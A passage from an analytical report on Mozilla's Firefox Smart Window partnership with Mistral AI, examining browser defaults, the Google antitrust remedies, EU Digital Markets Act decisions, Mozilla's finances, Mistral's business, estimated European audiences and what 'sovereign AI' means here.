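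On the day of the announcement, Downes (2026) answered Mozilla's warning about tech monopolies with "Fair enough" in *Mozilla and Mistral*. He was interested in the assistant's ability to learn from his browsing, and tried it while writing his post. When he asked who wrote the page he was viewing, it answered incorrectly. He didn't say which model he had selected, so the mistake may not have been Mistral's.

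Two days later, Rudra was more positive and recommended Smart Window to people who want help with research but don't want to set up an AI tool themselves. He based this on his earlier trial and did not describe a new test with Mistral's model.

In France, the developer site Developpez.com covered the deal in *La startup française Mistral AI et Mozilla annoncent un nouveau partenariat*. The article mostly repeated the companies' statements, emphasising privacy and the planned launches in the UK and Germany. There is little sign of a public reaction in Germany, where Smart Window had not yet launched. French users can best judge whether Mistral's model improves the assistant in their language, but they have published few reviews so far.

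## Is AI competition moving from models to the products that carry them?

AI competition is moving to products to some extent, as companies now compete for places in browsers and phones as well as on the quality of their models. Evidence from web search suggests that these places matter a lot. But browsers are only one of several ways to reach AI, and OpenAI closed its browser in August 2026 after less than ten months. Firefox is also a small browser that depends on Google for most of its income, which limits how much it can help competition.

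### Mozilla's argument

Mozilla opened its partnership announcement by claiming that AI competition had expanded, "practically overnight", from which model is best to which models people can access and "through which products". Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. People increasingly use AI inside products they already have, such as their browser.
2. A few companies own the browser, the search engine and the model together.
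3. Most people stay with whatever a product offers by default, so those companies can steer them towards their own models.
4. An independent browser that offers several companies' models gives other developers a way to reach people, which keeps competition open.

Mozilla gives no figures for these claims, and it only implies the point about defaults. "Overnight" is also an exaggeration, because Google has paid browser makers for the default search position since the 2000s, and Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in 2024.

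Besides browsers, "products" could include phones, operating systems, office software and the chatbot companies' own apps. This broad definition makes it easier to believe that products matter, but it also raises doubts about how much Firefox can do, since an open browser doesn't help someone who talks to Gemini through their phone.

### Do people reach AI through browsers?

There don't seem to be good public figures on how people divide their AI use between apps, websites and assistants built into browsers. The categories also overlap, since someone who opens ChatGPT's website in Firefox is using AI in a browser. Mozilla has no influence over which model that person uses, so its argument is about built-in assistants.

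The companies' behaviour suggests that they value the browser. In 2025 Google built Gemini into Chrome for desktop users in the United States, Microsoft gave Edge a Copilot Mode, and Perplexity released Comet. Perplexity also offered to buy Chrome for $34.5 billion, which was more than Perplexity itself was worth. An OpenAI executive testified that OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome if a court forced Google to sell it. In October OpenAI released its own browser, Atlas. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) presented it as part of an effort to turn the company into a kind of platform or operating system.

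Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, has a plausible explanation for this interest. He told SiliconANGLE that the browser already has "much of the context around what you're trying to do", such as open tabs and visited pages. A chatbot's website lacks this context unless the user pastes it in. Moore (2026) reports in *Striking the right balance*, an interview for TechRadar, that Varma sees the browser as one of the most important layers of the AI era.

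OpenAI then changed course, giving users about 30 days to save their bookmarks before Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026 (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). It moved the browsing features into its ChatGPT desktop app and pointed people who wanted help in Chrome to an extension. The commentary *Sunsetting ChatGPT Atlas* noted that Chrome users can therefore benefit from ChatGPT "without completely switching browsers".

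The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called this more of a reshuffle than a retreat from browsing, which seems right. OpenAI still wants people to use its products while they browse, and it apparently found it easier to reach them in Chrome than to persuade them to leave it. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* had anticipated the difficulty, noting that people could already use ChatGPT on the web, in its phone and desktop apps, by voice and through extensions. Arc, an earlier attempt to reinvent the browser, had barely passed a million App Store downloads after years of work.

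The Atlas episode only partly supports Mozilla's argument. If even OpenAI can't easily get people to change browsers, the companies that own the popular ones have a strong position. But OpenAI can reach Chrome's users without owning Chrome or paying for a default, so browser owners have less control over access to users than Mozilla suggests.

Phones may matter more than any of this. The Next Web's *The EU is about to tell Google that Gemini cannot have Android* reported that Google was completing the switch to Gemini as the assistant on more than two billion Android devices. Their owners will have Gemini whichever browser they prefer, and Smart Window doesn't run on phones.

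### Who owns the browser, the search engine and the model?

The table lists the four largest desktop browsers. Their shares are Cloudflare's estimates of human web traffic, compiled in TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). The estimates cover July to September 2026, except Safari's, which covers mid-June to mid-July.

| Browser | Desktop share | Usual default search engine | Built-in AI |
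|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Google) | 67.9% | Google | Google's Gemini |
| Edge (Microsoft) | 15.6% | Microsoft's Bing | Microsoft's Copilot |
| Firefox (Mozilla) | 7.4% | Google, which pays Mozilla | Models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral |
| Safari (Apple) | 7.0% | Google, which pays Apple | Apple's own AI features |

Google is the clearest example of a company that owns the browser, the search engine, the assistant and the models behind it. Microsoft has the first three, but Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Apple has no search engine, and in January 2026 it announced that it would base new versions of its AI models on Gemini. Mozilla's "handful" of companies is therefore mostly Google, with Microsoft as a much smaller rival, and if anything Mozilla understates Google's lead.

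It is less clear whether a built-in assistant attracts users to a browser. ITdaily's *Google Chrome Dominates Global Browser Market with 72 Percent* reported in autumn 2025 that Edge's desktop share had dropped from 11.73% to 10.37%, despite its links with Copilot. But Cloudflare's figures show Edge rising from 14.2% to 15.6% over the following year. Companies also install Edge on work computers, so neither change is much evidence of Copilot's effect. Mozilla's argument depends on the reverse effect, that a browser attracts users to an assistant.

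### Do defaults decide what people use?

The best evidence comes from search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 2,354 US desktop internet users. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches.

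The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three treatments or to a control group, where nothing changed. The table shows the results for people who started with Google.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose a default search engine, with help to set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Get $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then choose | 58% took the offer, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Get $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no reminder afterwards | 81% took the offer, and 46% of those still used Bing after two months |

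Asking Google users to choose a search engine moved about 1% of them to Bing. Getting them to try Bing first moved about 19%, and changing their default and leaving them alone moved about 37%. These figures come from multiplying the percentages for each group.

People stayed with Bing for different reasons. Of those who tried it for two weeks and then chose to keep it, 66% said it was better than they had expected. Of those still using Bing after their default had changed, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. So a default works partly because people don't pay attention to it and partly because it gives them experience with a product they wouldn't otherwise have tried.

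Many Google users didn't feel strongly about their search engine. Paying them $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%. But even $25 raised it only to 74%, so about a quarter cared a good deal about keeping Google.

Allcott and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate the effects of different policies. Showing Chrome users a choice of search engines when they first install the browser would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would leave people worse off by the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many would be stuck with a search engine they liked less. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users almost no worse off.

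The study's participants were paid survey-takers who were better educated and richer than the average American, and the experiment excluded phones. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, another had consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied Bing data. But the main results come from randomised groups and are large enough that these connections don't seem a good reason to dismiss them.

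### How far this applies to AI assistants

The experiment supports Mozilla's view that defaults are powerful, but it casts doubt on the idea that offering more options creates competition. If AI models are like search engines, adding Mistral Small 4 to a list will help Mistral little, though recommending it or making it the default could help a lot. Mozilla would then be helping Mistral by steering its users, a practice it criticises in other companies.

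However, nearly everyone in the experiment already knew Google well, while few Firefox users have a settled opinion about Qwen or Mistral Small 4. Without a favourite, users asked to choose might spread more evenly across the models, or they might pick "Fast" because the label sounds good. Mozilla could test this by showing the models in random order, with and without a recommendation, and publish how many people chose each one.

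Users may not notice which model is better, either. In another part of the experiment, the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some people who had agreed to use it. These people rated Bing's quality lower, but the researchers found no significant drop in its use. Their best estimate was a fall of 3.4 percentage points, and the data were consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. If people tolerate reversed search results, many will probably also accept a mediocre assistant, as long as it's already there.

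Personalisation could make defaults stronger for assistants than for search, because an assistant that has learned from months of browsing is harder to replace than a search engine. Within Firefox, Mozilla addresses this by letting all three built-in models draw on the same Memories, so someone who switches from Gemini to Mistral doesn't have to start again.

ChatGPT is the strongest evidence against the power of defaults. It became the best-known chatbot without a popular browser, phone operating system or dominant search engine behind it. People sought it out because it could do something their existing products could not. As built-in assistants improve, fewer people will have that reason to look elsewhere, so defaults may matter more for the next successful chatbot than they did for ChatGPT.

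### What the Google judgment allows

American courts are already dealing with defaults for AI products in the government's search case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text adverts shown with search results. A central issue was Google's payments of about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in products such as Safari and Firefox.

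The remedies cover generative AI as well as search. The law firm Winston & Strawn explained that the court wanted to stop Google from using its power in search to shut out AI challengers. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, several rules affect how Google can distribute Gemini in the United States:

- Google can't make phone makers include Gemini as a condition of licensing its app store.
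- Google can't pay phone makers or mobile networks to keep rival AI products off their devices.
- Google can pay a browser maker to make Google Search or Gemini the default, but only in contracts that last no more than a year.
- A payment for one default, such as in ordinary windows, can't depend on the browser maker also choosing Google for another, such as in private windows.
- These contracts must expressly allow the browser maker to promote rival search engines and AI products.

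The last rule protects deals like the one with Mistral, because Google can't use its default contract with Mozilla to stop Firefox from recommending Mistral to Americans. But the judgment would also let Google pay Mozilla to make Gemini the default in Smart Window, one year at a time, as long as Mozilla remained free to promote Mistral next to it. Nothing public suggests that Google has offered this, but the money would give Mozilla an obvious reason to consider it.

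The judgment also requires Google to share some search data and results with qualified competitors, who may use the data in AI products. That could help companies build assistants that search the web without depending on Google permanently.

Mehta rejected the toughest proposals, which included forcing Google to sell Chrome and banning all payments for defaults. According to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026), he feared a payment ban would hurt the companies receiving the money. They might keep Google as the default and get nothing for it, or take payments from search engines he considered worse.

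### Where the case stands

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Google vice president Mulholland (2026) wrote that people use Google because they want to, and pointed to testimony from Apple and Mozilla that they feature it for its quality. The Justice Department and a group of states also appealed on 3 February, according to Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026).

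In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, the U.S. Department of Justice asks the appeals court to correct Mehta's refusal to ban the payments. It argues that he never properly decided whether a ban was necessary to restore competition, and that he gave other considerations too much weight. It also defends his decision to cover AI products. The court had not yet scheduled a hearing. In *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against monopolies, says it expects one in early 2027. The group also says that the government is again seeking the sale of Chrome, but the department's brief makes a separate argument only for the payment ban.

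Several groups support a ban. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) objected that Mehta had condemned the payments in one ruling and left them in place in the next. The Knight-Georgetown Institute published a brief by eight economists, lawyers and technologists who want a stronger remedy. Tara Pincock of the Open Markets Institute, a campaign group, argued in *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search* that Google's monopoly would largely survive if the company could keep making the payments that created it. The group believes Google is now extending its monopoly power into AI.

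A ban might help Mistral by stopping Google from buying the default position for Gemini in other companies' browsers, but it might also ruin Firefox, which has just started offering Mistral's model.

### What the EU has done

The EU has concentrated on phones. Its Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses need in order to reach customers. The European Commission announced two legally binding decisions on 16 July 2026 in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

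The first decision requires Google to give rival AI assistants access to Android functions that Gemini already uses. From July 2027, people will be able to start another assistant with a voice command and have it act in their apps, for example to book a taxi. About 60% of EU users have an Android device. The second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors from January 2027, and AI chatbots that offer search can apply for the data.

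Google keeps some control over the Android functions. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, the Commission's final decision is less strict than its April draft and makes access to five of them depend on a certification scheme that Google will run. A rival might therefore need Google's approval to compete with Google's own assistant, and a slow or fussy process could remove much of the benefit.

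These decisions support Mozilla's broader claim that access to products now matters in AI, since the Commission evidently agrees. They do little for Firefox, and neither requires Google to offer other companies' models inside Chrome, which the Commission also regulates. If Mistral builds an assistant that qualifies, the Android decision could give it a much larger audience than Smart Window can. PPC Land reported that a separate case, about whether Google favours its own services in search results, was still unresolved in July.

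### Is Mozilla a gatekeeper too?

Mozilla decides which models fill Smart Window's three slots, and has apparently already dropped OpenAI's. It has not published an application process, and a developer it turned down would have trouble finding out why. Google has held one of the slots since the beta began, which is a little strange because Mozilla promotes Smart Window as an alternative to Big Tech's defaults.

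Mozilla makes similar decisions elsewhere in Firefox. According to *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries* (Rijo, 2026), in August 2026 it added Startpage, a privacy-focused search engine, as a built-in option in five European countries, brought Exa's search into Smart Window, and added Nvidia's game-streaming service to the browser. Firefox users had already been making more than a billion Startpage searches a year through add-ons. A company can therefore reach many Firefox users without Mozilla selecting it, though being selected helps.

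Mozilla replies that users can switch models at any time and connect a custom one. Switching is easy, and it sets Smart Window apart from Chrome's built-in assistant, which offers only Google's models. Custom models are a weaker answer because most people will never set one up. Chrome users can also get another company's model by installing the ChatGPT extension, which takes a few clicks.

A menu of fifty models would be useless to most people, so Mozilla has to choose a few. It is more reasonable to ask the company to be open about its choice than to object that it made one. Mozilla could publish its test results and disclose any payments to or from model developers.

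### How much can a small browser do?

Firefox's measured share varies by source. Cloudflare estimates how many web requests on its network come from people using each browser, while StatCounter counts page views on sites that carry its tracking code.

| | Cloudflare, July–September 2026 | StatCounter, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, all devices | 3.65% | 2.8% |
| Firefox, desktop | 7.40% | 6.11% |
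| Chrome, all devices | 68.60% | 66.36% |
| Chrome, desktop | 67.88% | 65.09% |

Cloudflare put Firefox's share of phone traffic at just 0.66%.

It's hard to say whether Firefox's desktop share is growing. Cloudflare's figures show it falling from 8.04% to 7.40% in a year. But Cubbins (2026), in *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam*, reported a share of 5.64% in November, down from the previous month but up from 4.26% a year earlier. A Mozilla employee pointed to the yearly gain. Firefox may have gained share on the sites one company measures and lost it on the sites the other measures, or one of the trends may be an error.

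Either way, Mistral can't expect a huge audience. Desktop computers account for about 46% of human web traffic, so desktop Firefox accounts for about 3.4%. If Smart Window were available everywhere, a tenth of desktop Firefox browsing took place in it, and a third of its users chose Mistral, Mistral's model would be available during about 0.1% of the world's browsing. The one-tenth and one-third figures are guesses, but they would have to be much higher for Mistral to noticeably affect the AI market.

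Firefox could still have some influence beyond its size. TechnologyChecker notes that no device comes with Firefox as its default browser, so its users installed it themselves or had someone install it for them. They may be more willing than most to try an unfamiliar model. The search experiment suggests that trying a product can change people's minds about it, and someone who likes Mistral in Firefox might then use it on their phone or at work. A working example could also make it harder for other browser makers to claim that an assistant has to come from one company.

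### Google's money

Mozilla's audited accounts for 2023 show that about $495 million of its $653 million in revenue, or 76%, came from royalties, mostly from Google for search. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, gave similar figures in the Google case in May 2025, testifying that Firefox brought in about 90% of the Mozilla Corporation's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google. The proportion may have changed since then, but Mozilla's recent warnings to the courts don't suggest that it has become independent of Google.

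In August 2026 Mozilla told the appeals court that a ban on Google's payments could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). A browser engine is the software that turns a site's code into a visible page. Mozilla cited its own research suggesting that its revenue would fall sharply if it replaced Google with Bing.

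TechCentral.ie reported that Mozilla wasn't taking a side in the wider case. But MediaPost's *Mozilla To Appeals Court* described a brief in which Mozilla asked the court to reverse Mehta's finding that its Google deal was "exclusive". Google is also challenging that finding, which is an important part of the case against it. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reported Google's argument that browser makers had themselves decided to have a single default. Mozilla has therefore argued for the result Google wants on both the payments and exclusivity.

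A month after defending the payments, Mozilla announced the Mistral deal and warned that a few companies could end up controlling the browser, search and AI. The two positions can be consistent, though they may look hypocritical. Mozilla argued in *The future of the web depends on getting this right* that courts could improve competition in search without harming competition between browsers, and asked for an exception for independent browser makers, meaning those that don't also sell devices or operating systems. Firefox's engine, Gecko, is the only major one that doesn't belong to Apple or Google.

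The small size of Mozilla's royalties helps its case. They totaled $495 million, which would be less than 2% of the $26 billion a year that Google has spent on defaults, even if Google had paid all of it. A court could ban the far larger payments to Apple and still allow those to Mozilla. Google would remain the default in Firefox, but that would be a small drawback compared with losing an independent browser engine, if Mozilla is right that the engine couldn't survive without the payments. Mozilla has a strong incentive to present its prospects as bleak, so a court should check that claim carefully.

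Mozilla's reliance on Google's money also means that Smart Window could weaken the business that pays for it if it became very popular. Mozilla earns money when people search with Google, but it pays for the computing behind each Smart Window answer and for Exa's web searches. When the assistant answers a question that the user would otherwise have typed into Google, Mozilla probably loses a little income and takes on a cost. It could try to solve this by charging for heavy use, showing adverts or selling the default position in the assistant, though selling the default would bring back the problem that Mozilla says it wants to avoid.

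Mozilla has been looking for other income for years. In 2024 it closed its social network and its virtual-reality business, and planned to invest in generative AI and broaden its sources of revenue. On 12 October 2026, Mozilla's *Découvrez Firefox Enterprise* introduced a version of the browser for institutions that are reconsidering who controls the technology they rely on. These customers might pay for an independent browser with a choice of AI models, and the ones most worried about depending on American technology are in Europe.

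## Does Firefox bring European sovereign AI to consumers?

Firefox brings a European model to consumers, but little of the independence that people usually mean by "sovereign AI". Mistral Small 4 is French and anyone can download it, but Smart Window users reach it through an American company's servers, and neither company has said who runs it. The audience is probably small too. A rough estimate puts it at 45,000 to 3 million users a month across Germany, France and the UK, while ChatGPT and Gemini each have around a billion.

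### How Mistral makes its money

Mistral sells mostly to businesses and public institutions. According to Sacra's investment research note *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, it shifted toward these customers after the Chinese company DeepSeek released two very strong, cheap open models around the start of 2025. Mistral could no longer expect to win by having the best open model. It now sells private installations of its models, with software tools and setup help, to customers such as the bank BNP Paribas, the carmaker Stellantis and the shipping company CMA CGM.

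Sales have grown quickly since then. Sharecast News (2026) reported in February that Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. Annualised revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year, so it's higher than what a fast-growing company has earned. In September, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* (Landauro and Howcroft) reported that the company expected to reach $1 billion by the end of 2026, with more than 125 customers.

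If those customers accounted for all the revenue, they would pay up to $8 million a year each on average. The true average is lower because Mistral also has small customers who pay by the token. A million Firefox users who each asked for ten page summaries a day would bring in about $3.4 million a year at list price. That may be less than one large corporate customer pays, so Mistral probably wants something other than direct sales from the partnership.

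### Who owns Mistral

In September 2026, eight days before the Firefox announcement, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of just over €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round, with the American investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the Scaleup fund as the European Commission's, so European industrial policy now supports Mistral financially.

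Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the other investors. The Europeans include ASML, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. The Americans include the chip designer Nvidia, the venture firm a16z and funds that BlackRock manages.

ASML is probably still the largest of these investors, though Mistral doesn't give the size of each stake. ASML became the main shareholder a year earlier with about 11%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder* (2025). The new money bought roughly 14% of the company, which would have diluted ASML's stake to about 9.4% if it had bought no new shares. But ASML took part in the round, so Samsung would have needed at least about two thirds of the new shares to overtake it.

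Mistral is large by European standards but small by American ones. Landauro and Howcroft put its valuation at $24 billion, compared with $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic has since gone public at a much higher valuation.

### What Mistral gets from a browser

Mistral has no operating system, browser or search engine, so people have to seek it out, whereas Google can put Gemini in front of billions of people who never asked for it. Mistral's chatbot was called Le Chat for most of its history and is now called Vibe. Mistral's website describes it as an "AI agent for long-horizon work", which sounds more like office software than a rival to ChatGPT.

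Firefox puts Mistral in a product that people already have open all day. This placement could be worth more to Mistral than the direct revenue, as the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests: many people who tried an unfamiliar search engine decided to keep it. Some people who come across Mistral in Firefox might later choose it at work, where Mistral makes its money.

But Mozilla keeps most of the relationship with the user. If the privacy terms work as described, Mistral can't study the conversations to improve its models, and can't identify users to offer them a subscription. Mozilla could also replace Mistral Small 4 with another model, and many users might not notice.

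### Other ways Mistral has reached consumers

Mistral has also tried to reach consumers more directly. Its phone app for the chatbot Le Chat, released in February 2025, passed a million downloads in about two weeks. Around the same time, the French mobile operator Free began giving subscribers to its 5G plan a year of the chatbot's paid version. Downloads and free subscriptions are useful signs of interest, but they don't show how many people use the chatbot regularly. Mistral doesn't seem to have published a recent user count.

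With Vibe, Mistral deals with customers directly as well as processing their requests. It controls the design, can charge for the service and decides which of its models to offer. But it has to attract users itself, in competition with companies that have far more money for advertising.

DuckDuckGo's chatbot service, which also offers Mistral Small 4, is closer to the Firefox deal. In both cases, an American company known for privacy offers Mistral as one of several models and stands between the model's operator and the user. Mistral gets a wider audience without paying to build one, but people may think of the service as DuckDuckGo's or Mozilla's.

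### How many Europeans could it reach?

Without usage figures for Smart Window, any estimate has to start with the number of Firefox users. There don't seem to be recent official figures for desktop users by country, but two indirect methods give a plausible range.

The lower figures are based on the number of computers. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* put the EU total at roughly 310 million desktops and laptops, or about 0.69 for each of its 450 million residents. At that rate, Germany's 84 million people would have about 57.9 million computers, and France and the UK, with 69 million people each, would each have about 47.5 million. This assumes that the UK resembles the EU. TechnologyChecker gives Firefox's share of human desktop traffic in summer 2026 as 20.86% in Germany, 14.94% in France and 6.48% in the UK. Multiplying each country's computers by Firefox's share there gives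 a total of 22.3 million computers with Firefox.

The higher figures are based on user counts from 2017. Firefox had 26.5 million monthly users in Germany and 13.6 million in France that year, according to Mozilla's *Public Data Report 2018* (2018). It had 277 million worldwide on desktop computers that August, according to gHacks' *Mozilla publishes Firefox Public Data Report*. *A Browser’s Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026) gave a worldwide figure of about 200 million for July 2026, or 72% of the 2017 total. Reducing the German and French counts by the same proportion gives 19.1 million and 9.8 million. The 2017 list didn't include the UK, but applying the ratio between the British and French traffic shares suggests about 4.3 million users there.

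This second method errs high because today's 200 million includes phones (Mozilla, 2026), and Smart Window doesn't run on phones. Both methods also count copies of Firefox rather than people, so someone who uses Firefox on both a laptop and a work computer could be counted twice.

The next step is to guess how many of these people use Smart Window and choose Mistral. The percentages in the table are assumptions.

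| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox on desktop, Germany | 12.1 million | 19.1 million |
| Firefox on desktop, France | 7.1 million | 9.8 million |
| Firefox on desktop, UK | 3.1 million | 4.3 million |
| Total | 22.3 million | 33.2 million |
| Use Smart Window each month (assumption) | 1% | 15% |
| Of those, use Mistral (assumption) | 20% | 60% |
| Monthly users of Mistral in Firefox | about 45,000 | about 3 million |

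The low case isn't especially pessimistic, since Firefox's built-in VPN had about 800,000 active users in June, or 0.4% of all Firefox users. However, people's need for a VPN is a poor guide to their need for an assistant.

The high case would be a remarkable success, since it requires 15% of Firefox users to adopt one optional feature of one browser. Arcep (2026), the French telecoms regulator, reported that half of the people in France had used AI tools in 2025 and that 34% of generative AI users did so daily, which suggests that only slightly more, about 17% of the population, used any generative AI every day. Mozilla would also have to recommend Mistral strongly for 60% of Smart Window users to end up with it.

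A less extreme guess is that 5% use Smart Window and a third of those use Mistral. With the lower count of Firefox users, that gives about 370,000 people.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Alphabet reported in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. Even the estimate's high case is about 0.3% of Gemini's total, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the companies' figures are worldwide and the estimate covers three countries.

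France allows a fairer comparison, and it was probably the only one of the three countries where Smart Window was available by early December. The same assumptions give between 14,000 and 880,000 French users. Arcep's survey implies that around 30 million people in France had used AI tools, so Mistral in Firefox would reach at most 3% of them.

Germany accounts for more than half of the potential European audience, so the German launch is more important to Mistral than the French one. Firefox had 38.2 million monthly users in the United States in 2017, nearly three times as many as in France. If that ratio still roughly holds, the partnership has so far offered European AI to more Americans than Europeans.

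#### Could European rules enlarge the audience?

The EU has already helped Firefox on phones. Since March 2024, its Digital Markets Act has required iPhones and Android phones to show people a choice of browsers. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries. Starting 15 months after the rule took effect, use was about 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the rule.

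Apple showed the choice to existing users, while Google mostly showed it on new devices, which probably explains much of the difference. The iPhone increase also started from a low base. Two of the seven researchers work for Mozilla, which supplied the data, but their method is standard and the iPhone effect is too large to dismiss easily.

None of this helps Mistral much yet, because Smart Window runs only on desktop computers, where the rules have had little effect. Mozilla wants regulators to change that. If Windows had to offer a similar choice, Firefox might gain desktop users in the countries where Mistral most wants them. Firefox needs the help because its share of German desktop traffic fell from 22.53% to 20.86% in a year.

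### Is it sovereign?

Mistral used a stricter definition of sovereignty in its funding statement a week before the Firefox announcement. It wrote that sovereign AI means keeping control in four ways: the data stays inside the organisation, the customer can control and customise the model, the computing is private and predictable, and the customer can control and audit the finished system.

Smart Window with Mistral Small 4 fails most of this list. The user's question and the pages it concerns leave the computer, the user can't adjust the model, someone else owns the hardware, and an ordinary person can't audit the service. Mistral wrote that definition for banks and governments that can afford their own servers, and a free consumer service could hardly meet it. But "sovereign AI in everyone's hands" therefore describes a much weaker product than the one Mistral sells to HSBC.

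It is more useful to ask four separate questions, because the answers differ.

#### Who makes the model?

Mistral, which develops the models, is a French company despite its foreign investors, just as ASML is Dutch despite its American shareholders. This is the clearest sense in which the deal is European. It has some practical value because French staff decide what the models learn and how they behave, and French and EU authorities can regulate the company.

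#### Who can run it?

Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the Mistral models, so users don't have to depend even on Mistral. If the company went bankrupt or an American firm bought it, people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

Open weights aren't specifically European, since the American gpt-oss-120B and the Chinese Qwen model give people the same freedom. That freedom also matters more to a university or a city council than to someone at home with a normal laptop.

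#### Where does the data go?

A question asked in France may well leave Europe, even though the model answering it is French. Mozilla's proxy is probably in the United States, and web searches go to Exa, an American company. Neither Mozilla nor Mistral has said who hosts the model.

The companies could improve this fairly easily. Mistral is building its own computing capacity in Europe, including a €1.2 billion investment in Sweden announced in February. If Mozilla ran a proxy in the EU and used Mistral's servers there, requests from France could stay in Europe, except for web searches. The companies may already do this, but it would be strange for them not to advertise it.

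#### Whose law applies?

European data-protection law covers French users, but American law also applies to Mozilla. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if it stores the data abroad. Moving the servers to Paris wouldn't prevent such demands as long as Mozilla operated them. The act would also apply to Google if it turned out to be the host.

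Zero data retention is a good defence here, because Mozilla can't hand over a chat it has already deleted, but it isn't perfect. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, for a copyright case. The order exempted business customers with zero-retention agreements, which is encouraging for Smart Window, but another court might decide differently. American authorities could also demand the account details and usage records that Mozilla keeps.

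People who care most about these questions can avoid the proxy by connecting Mistral's own paid service as a custom model. A French company would then make the model and handle the requests under French law, although it could still use foreign subcontractors. Vibe in the Firefox sidebar is a simpler way to avoid Mozilla's servers, though it does less.

### Why Europeans want their own supplier

The main argument for a home-grown supplier is that a foreign one can stop serving its customers. Landauro and Howcroft reported that the United States limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models in June 2026. Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, did not name Anthropic but told them that "there is politics involved in the access of these solutions" and that customers shouldn't put their supply chains at risk.

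This is a strong argument for a hospital or a bank. If staff rely on a model every day and the supplier withdraws it, rebuilding the software around another model could take months. An open-weight model on the institution's own servers removes much of that risk.

The argument is weaker for someone who wants a summary of a news article. If Gemini disappeared from Firefox, that person could pick another model in a few seconds. Mistral in Smart Window also might not remain available during a political dispute, because the service depends on Mozilla. An American order that stopped Mozilla from serving Europeans would cut them off from the French model along with the others. That seems unlikely, but sovereignty is supposed to guard against such events.

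A better argument for consumers concerns the whole population more than any one person. If nearly everyone in France used two American assistants, the two companies that made them would have a lot of influence over how French people find information, what the assistants refuse to discuss and how well they handle French. A healthy European alternative would limit that influence even for people who never used it, because the American companies would have to compete with it. But Mistral would need a substantial number of users to have this effect, and a few hundred thousand people in Firefox wouldn't be enough.

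### American chips, cloud and capital

Critics usually say that European AI champions still depend on the United States for everything their models run on. This is partly true of Mistral.

Chips are the hardest dependence to remove. A French ministry that runs Mistral Small 4 on its own servers still needs American processors from Nvidia. Mistral writes that it is the only company building the "full stack" of models, computing and products, but its stack doesn't include chips. An American export ban would stop Mistral from buying the next generation of chips, and its models would gradually fall behind, though the chips Europe already has would keep working. Europe has some bargaining power because the factories that make Nvidia's chips need machines from the Dutch company ASML.

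Mistral has made more progress on the cloud, where it is building its own data centres. Even there, a major customer is the American company Microsoft, which agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, according to Landauro and Howcroft. The money helps Mistral build capacity that it might not otherwise be able to afford. But a customer that large will have influence over Mistral's plans, and losing it would be a serious problem.

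American capital is probably the least worrying of the three. A minority investor such as a16z can't take back its money or withdraw a published model. The risk would come from a sale of the whole company, which European governments would probably try to block.

Firefox has a similar weakness, since most of its funding still comes from Google. heise online's *Mozilla Reorganizes Firefox Leadership and Focuses on AI* reported that Mozilla wants to change this by broadening its products over three years.

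Mistral is still useful despite these dependencies, because a country that relies only on foreign chips is less exposed than one that also relies on a foreign model. But sovereignty is a matter of degree, and Mistral seldom presents it that way in its marketing.

### Mozilla's partnership with Mila

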